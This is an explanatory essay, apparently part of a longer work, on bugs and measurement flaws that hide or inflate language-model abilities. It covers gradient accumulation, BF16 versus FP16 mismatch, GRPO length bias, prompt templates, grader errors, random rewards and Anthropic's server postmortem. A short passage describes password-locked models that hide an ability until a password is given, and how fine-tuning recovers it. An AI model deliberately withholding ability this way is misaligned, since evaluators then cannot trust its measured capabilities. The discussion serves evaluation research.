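Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a user called Zhaofeng with noticing the discrepancy in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, found that the division by the number of tokens caused it. When they removed the division, the loss curves for all batch sizes coincided. A popular explanation had been rounding errors from adding many small gradients, but researchers saw the same effect when they added the gradients in a more precise format.

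The fix is to add up the losses of all the tokens, then divide once by the total number of tokens. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) does this in a few lines of code, which the company wrote within a day of hearing about the problem. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) describes most training frameworks as affected. The error had survived for at least three years in widely used code, even though someone had pointed it out.

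The bug was probably not hiding much ability. The faulty average also affected the loss displayed to users, so part of the gap between the curves was measurement error. In the example above, the same weights give a loss of 3.0 or 2.2, depending on the averaging method. Daniel and Michael checked whether the trained weights differed. As the number of small batches increased, the distance from the weights of a full-batch run grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286, compared with 0.0068 from ordinary rounding. But they reported no task scores, and different weights do not necessarily make a model worse.

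They also warned that the error affected pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. But by their own algebra, the error disappears when every batch contains the same number of tokens, and pre-training programs commonly pack text into blocks of a fixed length. It probably did the most harm in fine-tuning on questions and answers of very different lengths.

Programmers can still make the mistake after the correction. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, those who write their own loss function need to include the token count, because otherwise the library doesn't divide by it. In August 2026, DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrected a related mistake in another training library. When a loss combined two passes through a model, the library scaled the gradient from only one of them.

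### Two programs with the same weights

Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to, say, a maths problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones. To save time, developers generate the answers with a fast program called the inference engine and compute the gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights, so they should give every token the same probability.

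Because computers round, two engines that add the same numbers in a different order can reach different results. BF16, the number format that most developers use for training, has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. If a program starts with 1 and adds 0.003 twice, each sum rounds back to 1. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.006, which rounds up to about 1.0078. These differences build up from layer to layer.

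The training rule assumes the answers came from the training engine's probabilities, but they came from slightly different ones, so the gradient is biased. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out a second problem. Training fits the weights to the training engine, but users get their answers from the inference engine.

The usual remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by

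training engine's probability / inference engine's probability

If the training engine gives a token a probability of 30% and the inference engine gives it 20%, the token is weighted by 1.5. Occasionally the two probabilities differ so much that a single token gets an enormous weight. Programmers then cap the weight or discard the token, which brings back some of the bias. Qi and colleagues estimate that common versions of this correction add about 25% to the cost of training.

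They proposed changing the number format instead. BF16 and the older FP16 both use 16 bits, one of them for the sign, but divide up the rest differently:

| | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits, which set the range | 5 | 8 |
| Fraction bits, which set the precision | 10 | 7 |
| Smallest ordinary positive number | 0.00006 | 1.2 × 10^−38 |
| Largest number | about 66,000 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |

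In FP16, both orders of addition in the example give 1.0059.

Many gradients are tiny, and FP16 rounds them to zero unless the program multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by the same factor. BF16 doesn't need this workaround, so it became the default for pre-training, and people kept it for reinforcement learning. By that stage, the values in the model have stabilized in size, and precision matters more than range. Like R2D2's zero start state, BF16 was a sensible choice that people carried into a setting where it worked less well. Switching back to FP16 takes one configuration setting or a few lines of code.

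### What FP16 gained

Qi and colleagues built a test that a sound training method should pass. They had a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) answer each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, training should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. If accuracy stays well below that, the training method is probably at fault.

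The test used two codebases, VeRL and Oat. In BF16, GRPO, a popular training rule related to PPO, peaked at 73% accuracy in one and 84% in the other before collapsing. Capping the ratio for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. The only BF16 correction that remained stable discarded answers whose ratio, taken over the whole answer, was too high. With it, the model learned slowly and reached 95%. With FP16 and plain importance sampling, accuracy reached 99%. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the FP16 model scored 39% and the best BF16 model 34%.

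The 99% run differed from the 95% run in its training rule as well as its number format, but other experiments separate the two effects better. FP16 improved stability and final scores with every rule tested, and the rules performed almost identically under FP16. Several of the elaborate corrections had apparently been making up for rounding, much as the published remedies for unstable BERT training had been making up for a missing bias correction. Training also became stable when the researchers kept BF16 for training but used a 32-bit format in the inference engine, though generating the answers took nearly three times as long. This supports their explanation that the disagreement between the training and inference engines caused the instability.

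The method already had the potential to produce this ability. Running the original model in a different format made little difference. On one set of competition questions, it scored 62.4% in BF16, 63.1% in FP16 and 62.4% in the 32-bit format.

### Limits found in 2026

Later experiments reproduced the smaller mismatch but not always the higher scores. *Relax* (2026), a description of a training system, reports a comparison of the formats on Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. FP16 cut the average disagreement between the engines' log-probabilities from 0.0122 to 0.0016. In that experiment the flaw had only slowed learning. With FP16, the average reward turned positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but both runs ended at about the same level.

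Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found a case where FP16 failed to prevent a collapse. They trained the base (pre-trained) version of Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 maths problems. In BF16, accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply, and FP16 training collapsed in much the same way. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, which suggests that rounding was not its only cause. They suspect that noisy updates push the weights into regions where small rounding differences have larger effects.

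They argued for a lower learning rate because the useful progress of an update grows in proportion to the rate, while the harm from noise grows with its square. Halving the rate therefore halves the progress but cuts the harm to a quarter. A low rate throughout would waste time early on, so they kept the normal rate at first and began halving it some time after the model's answers suddenly became about three times as long. This stabilised training in both formats. The two groups used different models, problems and settings, and it is still unclear why FP16 was enough for only one of them.

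Rounding also affects mixture-of-experts models differently. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the training and inference engines then do different calculations. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared such a model with an ordinary one. In the ordinary model, the differences were small, about the size expected from BF16 rounding. In the mixture-of-experts model, rounding explained most of the small differences, but mismatched expert choices greatly amplified the large ones. Qi and colleagues had found that FP16 helped a mixture-of-experts model too, perhaps because finer rounding changes fewer choices. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to record the experts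 that the inference engine used and make the training engine use the same ones.

Yu and colleagues' own correction came close to being another hidden capability. They cap each token's importance ratio at

1 + λ × (1 − p)

where p is the training engine's probability for the token and λ is a constant. When p is almost 1, the cap becomes so tight that it starts to trim rounding errors instead of real disagreements. They therefore never let 1 − p fall below 0.005. Without that minimum, average accuracy was 29.0% instead of 34.8%, and a researcher who had left it out could easily have concluded that the whole idea was a poor one.

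### GRPO and the length of wrong answers

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. It takes a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO then divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer.

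*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this last division also biases training by answer length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as one of 100 tokens, so each of its tokens gets only a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among right answers, it favours the short ones.

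Dividing by the standard deviation causes a smaller distortion. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if only one is, so the harder question gets about 1.5 times the weight. This unintended weighting makes very easy and very hard questions count for more than those in between.

Liu and colleagues deleted both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The correction saved computation but revealed no new mathematical ability. They also report a record 43.3% on AIME 2024 for a model with 7 billion weights, but that result came from a complete training recipe, including the choice of model, questions and prompt format, so it doesn't measure the effect of the correction alone.

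The bias had supported the common but doubtful interpretation that R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training because the model was learning to reflect. Some of the growth may well have been useful, because answers also lengthened under the corrected rule while rewards were rising. But under ordinary GRPO, they kept lengthening after rewards had begun to level off.

All five of the open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues list also divided by length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Some of that code was older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the division came from pre-training, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by it only rescales the loss. Answers vary in length, so dividing by length changes what the model learns from them. Qi and colleagues later found a bug in VeRL's version of the corrected rule, Dr. GRPO, and had to fix it before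 running their experiments.

### The wrong template

Liu and colleagues' more striking result involved no training. A base model has only learned to continue text, so researchers usually wrap a question in a template that makes an answer the natural continuation. The R1 template introduces a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with labels around each part. The Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a clearly marked final answer.

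They tried these on two base models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, using five sets of maths problems. They also tried the traditional method of showing the model four worked examples first, and tried giving it nothing but the question. The average scores were:

| Prompt | Model with 1.5 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
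| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The same 7-billion-weight model could appear to have no mathematical ability or a good deal of it, depending on a few lines of text around the question. With the R1 template, it also looked worse than the much smaller model. The ability was already in the weights, and anyone could have revealed it by deleting the template.

Liu and colleagues could not see Alibaba's pre-training text, but they guess that it may have included questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. The flaw was a mismatch between a particular model and a particular prompt, so leaving out the template would not help every model. The Llama and DeepSeek models they tested were more likely to answer a question when it came in the R1 template.

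The mismatch also changes how much reinforcement learning seems to teach. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model with each template and with none, and all the versions reached about 40% when trained on suitable questions. Training appears to have added 32 percentage points if the starting score is the 7.9% measured with the R1 template, but only about seven if it is the 33.1% measured with the bare question. Most of the apparent improvement came from recovering performance that the template had suppressed. Similarly low starting scores have inflated the reported gains in other reinforcement learning papers. With the Qwen template, training on simple school arithmetic problems nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test questions, which also suggests that training was bringing out existing skill rather than teaching new mathematics.

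### Three faults in Claude's servers

A finished model can also lose ability if the code that runs it changes. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, traced the complaints to three faults, none of which had altered the weights.

The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this much more common on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because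 the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

The second fault was a configuration error on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which could put a Thai or Chinese word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. It affected Sonnet 4 for about nine days and two Opus models for four. Anthropic did not say what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

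The third came from rounding, like the mismatch between training and inference engines. To choose the next token, Claude's software keeps the most probable candidates, usually enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and draws one of them at random. The models calculate probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the code for TPUs, ran some steps in 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

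In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers corrected the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which seemed to have become unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain models and batch sizes, the method sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually changed to an exact method, after finding that it was no longer as slow as it had been. Rahtz had run into a similar problem when fixing a dropout error broke his training.

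### Why tests missed the faults

Anthropic runs benchmarks before it releases a change and tries the change on a small group of servers first. Its engineers later wrote that they had relied too much on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an occasional bad token may not spoil the final answer. Privacy rules also limited their access to the conversations where errors had occurred.

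A benchmark could have revealed little in early August. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the average score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a fall that small would be indistinguishable from chance variation. But a user whose messages kept going to the wrong server would have noticed within minutes. Anthropic has since written tests that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and said that it would run tests continuously on the systems customers use.

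A test result can also depend on which company hosts the model. Customers can use Sonnet 4 directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The routing fault peaked at 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's, and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect the cloud services. On 31 August, someone testing the model through Anthropic could therefore have obtained a lower score than someone testing the same weights through Google.

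### Later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team removed those machines. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce had made answers switch language mid-sentence. Performance also fell each time Codex summarised a long conversation to free up space. Other suspected causes turned out to be harmless, including two extra line breaks in the prompt. Users may also have been giving Codex harder work, as their set-ups had become more complicated.

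Anthropic had another episode in spring 2026, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes to three overlapping product changes. This time the faults were in the software around the model, not in the servers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level on 4 March because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. After users objected, it restored the old default on 7 April.

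The second change was meant to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a conversation after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. It repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week. Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models, and the newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug.

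The third change was a single instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. When complaints came in, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They deleted the instruction four days after its release.

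There was at least one shorter episode that spring. In May 2026 the head of Codex acknowledged that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in that product for 48 hours, according to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

### Restored service and hidden ability

Nearly all of these repairs to running services restored what users had had a few weeks earlier. The lowered reasoning default only partly hid the ability, since users could still choose the higher setting, though most kept the default. None of the repairs showed that Claude or GPT-5.5 could do more than its developer had already measured.

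In these cases, internal tests failed to reproduce the problems at first, and the companies began to look because users remembered better answers. Users have no better answers to remember if a fault is present when a model is released. If a company had launched a model with the broken token selection, or with reasoning that vanished at every turn, users would probably have taken the results for the model's normal level. Researchers who had only ever used the Qwen base models with the R1 template were in roughly that position, because they had no earlier, better score for comparison.

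## Judging what a system can do when the test may be broken

When a system scores low and nobody has seen it do better, an evaluator has to work out whether it lacks the ability or something in the test set-up got in its way. Successes are easier to interpret, because a model that solves a hard problem must have been able to solve it, barring a lucky guess, a leaked answer or a grading error.

### How much a failure should count

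Suppose an evaluator thinks it is an even bet whether a model has some ability. A capable model would still fail the test 30% of the time because of a flaw in the set-up, and a model without the ability would always fail. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 = 23%

A second failure lowers it to about 8% and a third to under 3%, as long as the failures are independent.

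Two tests of the same model often aren't independent. If both run on the same code and the flaw is in that code, a capable model that fails the first test will also fail the second, so the chance that the model is capable stays at 23% no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test. If shared code accounts for half of the possible flaws, the second failure lowers the chance only to 16%. For the same reason, results from one word2vec library could not confirm results from another that had copied the same missing division.

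The 30% is also a guess. It might be 5% for a well-tried test and a familiar kind of model, and one failure would then leave a 5% chance that the model has the ability. For a new kind of model and an untried prompt it might be 70%, and one failure would leave a 41% chance. An evaluator therefore often learns more by looking for flaws in the set-up than by running the test again.

Models sometimes fail questions because they give no usable answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on factual questions before and after training for reasoning. An ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave no usable answer to 2,492 questions, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%).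 If every missing answer had been counted as wrong, the training could have seemed to add knowledge, when it had mainly made the model more likely to answer. DeepSeek's R1 answered more questions than the model it was trained from, but it was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%).

### Baselines that were too low

A flaw that lowers only the untrained model's score can make the gain from training look like new ability, as it did for the Qwen models tested with the R1 template.

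In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the model before reinforcement learning than its developer or an independent standardised test had found. In several cases, even the score after reinforcement learning was lower than the developer's or independent score for the original model. The likely causes included unsuitable answer formats, poor sampling settings and limits on answer length.

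One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported that even random rewards could improve a model's mathematics. The standardised scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Both tested the same four untrained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Untrained model | Shao and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
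|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.3% |

For the first model, using the higher baseline takes 14.9 points off every gain:

| What earned a reward in training | Reported gain | Trained score | Margin over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% | 12.2 |
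| The right answer, with one training problem | 26.0 | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

A commenter on the essay objected to this kind of subtraction because the two scores come from different tests. A better test might add 15 points to every model, trained or untrained, and the original gain would then stand. The commenter argued that only running the same test on both models could settle this. The essayists agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They accepted the commenter's milder reading, that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, though the conclusions could still be true. They also asked why anyone should credit training with better reasoning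 if changing the settings could raise accuracy too.

Another weakness is that some of the official Qwen scores came from prompts with worked examples, which not all of the papers had used. Chandak and colleagues conceded that this was not entirely fair, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

Results from other trained models help answer the objection, because Hochlehnert and colleagues ran those models and their untrained versions on the same test. Three groups had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary rewards, and their models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%, compared with 64.3% before training. The gains of 12 to 15 points are real, but only about half of the 29 points that Shao and colleagues reported from rewarding right answers. A better test evidently raises the untrained model's score more than the trained model's.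 The question remains open for random rewards, since none of these models was trained with them.

Two tests can agree because they share a flaw, as the last row of the first table may show. Two groups found that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 3% of the problems. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found that nearly all of this model's outputs ran until they hit the length limit, so a grading program could seldom find an answer. If this also happened in the two earlier tests, their agreement is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve the problems. A version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 57.5%, although that training may also have taught it some mathematics.

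### How far settings move a score

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on small tests commonly varied by 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, could move a score by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation harnesses lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's at 26.6%.

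Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of bad settings. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a real gain of 10 points should be obvious. Open-RS3, a small reasoning model, had a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7%. Over ten runs it averaged 29.7%, while the model it was trained from averaged 28.7%. Tu and colleagues separately measured Open-RS3 at 30.9% over 32 runs. DeepScaleR, which other developers trained from the same starting model, kept a clear advantage, at 37.0%.

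Liu and colleagues reported a record 43.3% on the same competition for their 7-billion-weight model, based on a single run. Hochlehnert and colleagues got an average of 28.0% when they ran the model ten times with different sampling settings.

Published scores can be too high or too low. Tu and colleagues compared 14 of them with their own standardised results and found that eight were higher and six lower. One Nvidia model's published score was 8.7 points too high on one set of problems and 6.4 points too low on another. The largest differences were for scores that were too high, which would make sense if researchers check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones.

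A comparison can also mislead when one model gets more attempts than the other. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. If the trained model gets five attempts and the untrained one gets only one, two equally capable models will appear to differ by 47 percentage points. Tu and colleagues found such unequal comparisons repeatedly in the literature.

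### Answers the grader could not find

A grading program marks a right answer wrong if it cannot find the answer in the model's response. In one of Lyu's examples, a science question about a runner's speed, the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model gave the same answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. A grader that looked only for the box marked the untrained model wrong and the trained model right.

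Lyu compared four pairs of models with 7 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. With graders copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. Lyu then regraded the same outputs with a program that accepted an answer either in a box or in a sentence, and the gain fell to 4.0 points. So 82% of the apparent improvement was a change in where the models wrote their answers. When other language models read a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

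For one pair of models and 500 school science questions, the choice of grader could even turn the gain into a loss:

| How the grader looked for an answer | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | 30.6 points |
| In a box or a clearly worded statement | 9.8 points |
| In a box, then any suitable letter in the text | 1.0 point |
| Only on a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The third of the graders was probably the most accurate here, because it found answers from the untrained model that the second, Lyu's own program, had missed.

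In a pair of models with 32 billion weights, trained by another method, the format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, not 82%. The untrained model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. Lyu also used new prompts rather than repeating the developers' own tests, so the published gains for these models may be much less inflated. The same problem could still affect other models. Lyu found 17 published results of this kind in a survey of recent models, and at least 13 came from programs that read the answer out of generated text.

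*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program that took the last option mentioned as the answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the alternatives were wrong, the program recorded one of those alternatives instead. This penalised the wordier model and created a false gain of 29.8 points for the one the researchers had fine-tuned. They believed the result and wrote it up before finding the mistake. The gain was 18 standard errors from zero, so a larger test would only have made them more confident.

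A poor answer format can also interfere with training. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, found that reinforcement learning was less stable when the prompt specified "Answer:" instead of the boxed format that the model already tended to use before training.

### Why random rewards seemed to teach mathematics

Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models from other developers gained little or got worse. A low baseline explains part of Qwen's gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the official chat template lowered two untrained Qwen models' scores by about 20 to 28 points, and that much of the gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template.

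Shao and colleagues had another explanation. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Across all kinds of reward, most of the improvement came on problems where the model had switched from words to code.

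They tested this by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model did worse when it used code. But code cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, rewarding the format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score.

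Random rewards probably push the model in a consistent direction because of clipping, which limits how much training can change a token's probability in one round. Otherwise they should cancel out, since GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 90% can fall only to 72% before clipping stops the push, but it can never reach its upper limit of 108%. Clipping therefore blocks some downward pushes on common tokens but no upward ones, so the model does more of what it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B meant writing more code.

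When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, scores no longer improved steadily but rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same kind of drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO came to favour whichever was more likely at the start, while an older method without its modifications did not.

Wu and colleagues proposed instead that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the wording exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern in other Qwen models.

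To avoid leaked questions, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems from random numbers. Rewarding right answers on these problems improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They concluded that leakage was the main cause of the earlier success. But these problems also differ in kind from those in MATH-500, and a change of approach that helps with word problems may not help with them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of memory from that of code.

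Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, suggested in the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the model may have trained on near-copies of the test problems, with different numbers and solutions that used code. If so, clipping would explain why random rewards changed the model, and this earlier training would explain why the change raised its score. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this, because the training text is not public.

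Under any of these explanations, most of what random rewards brought out was already in the weights. Lambert cautioned against applying this to all reinforcement learning, because academic experiments used far less computation than leading companies did, and larger runs might teach new behaviour.

### Revealing an ability or supplying it

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a set-up until the model succeeds may end up doing part of the task for it. But the sentence about Python contains no mathematics, so the extra 15 points must have come from the model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* provides an even clearer case, in which meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. A gain from a prompt that explained how to solve each type of problem would be weaker evidence of existing ability, because a model could follow the explanation without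 having known the method.

The distinction is harder to draw for agents, whose set-up may include tools, notes and a way of viewing the task. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If the adaptation only presents the test in a form the model handles well, the standard score understated the model's ability, much as a limited list of actions had held back the game-playing agent IMPALA. But if the adaptation includes a strategy for the puzzles, some of the improvement is due to the people who wrote that strategy.

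One way to check whether the set-up explains a high score is to give the same set-up to a weaker model. If that model also jumps to a high score, the set-up probably accounts for much of the result. Another way is to try the set-up on new tasks that its designers had not seen. Which score matters depends on the purpose. The higher score is the relevant one for judging what people could do with Astra, because users can adapt their set-ups too. Comparing Astra with a rival requires scores for which both models received equal help.

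*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a borderline case. The researchers had a model write solutions but replaced about 4% of its tokens with those chosen by a version trained with reinforcement learning. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from that training. The original model could evidently carry out nearly every step but could not reliably make a few decisive choices. Under the stricter definitions of hidden capability, replacing even this few tokens counts as help with the task.

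For most models, nobody knows the highest score that better elicitation could reach. The password-locked models are an exception, because typing the password reveals it. In experiments, fine-tuning these models on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full ability without the password. Reinforcement learning also often worked when researchers had no demonstrations but could grade answers. An evaluator who suspects a hidden ability therefore has a reasonable chance of finding it with modest training. But a lock that researchers add on purpose may be easier to break than an obstacle that arises by accident, and even a little training can teach a new ability instead of revealing an existing one. Training a model known to lack the ability on the same demonstrations helps distinguish these two cases.

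### Checks and what they cost

The easiest check is to read some of the failed answers. The evaluator can also count how often the grader found any answer, and how often the model ran out of space. If the grader found few answers from either model, the scores may be a poor measure of ability. Regrading stored answers with a second program doesn't require running the model again, and Lyu did it on a laptop. It would have caught the scoring error in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, but it cannot repair answers spoiled by a bad prompt or temperature.

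A second check is to run a model known to have the ability through the same code. In the earlier example, suppose a pass by this reference model lowers the chance of a disabling flaw from 30% to 5%. A single failure by the new model then leaves a 5% chance that it has the ability, compared with 23% without the check. The check takes one more run of the test, and it works only if the reference model resembles the new one in the relevant ways. For example, a reference model that always boxes its answers will pass even if the grader cannot read answers in any other format.

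Trying several prompts and seeds takes more compute. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, the best sampling settings for each model, and a token limit high enough for long answers. On AIME's 30 questions, ten runs of up to 32,768 tokens per answer use at most 9.8 million tokens. Testing four prompts this way would take up to 39 million, and testing both the trained and untrained models would double that. The prompts should include the bare question and the format each model learned in training, because the best prompt differs between models.

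Checking for leaked questions is fairly easy. The evaluator cuts each question short and sees whether the model can complete it. Success is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but failure is only weak evidence against a leak, because the model may have learned from a reworded copy. New questions are safer, but experts need time to write good ones, and program-generated questions tend to cover a narrow range of skills.

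The most demanding checks involve more training. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or otherwise meaningless rewards as a control. In the original experiment, rewarding right answers raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of what the correct rewards contributed than the full gain. This control requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have, and at least one additional training run, or more if results vary between seeds. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations needs similar access but much less computation.

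Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds, equal numbers of attempts, a count of unanswered questions and a check for leaks before anyone treats a gain in reasoning as established. They acknowledge that this makes testing more expensive but consider it necessary when people will use the results to justify deploying a model. Chandak and colleagues asked for every answer to be published along with the scores, so that outsiders can look for grading errors even when a developer keeps the weights private. Publishing the answers adds almost no expense.

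## Do hidden flaws make AI progress hard to forecast?

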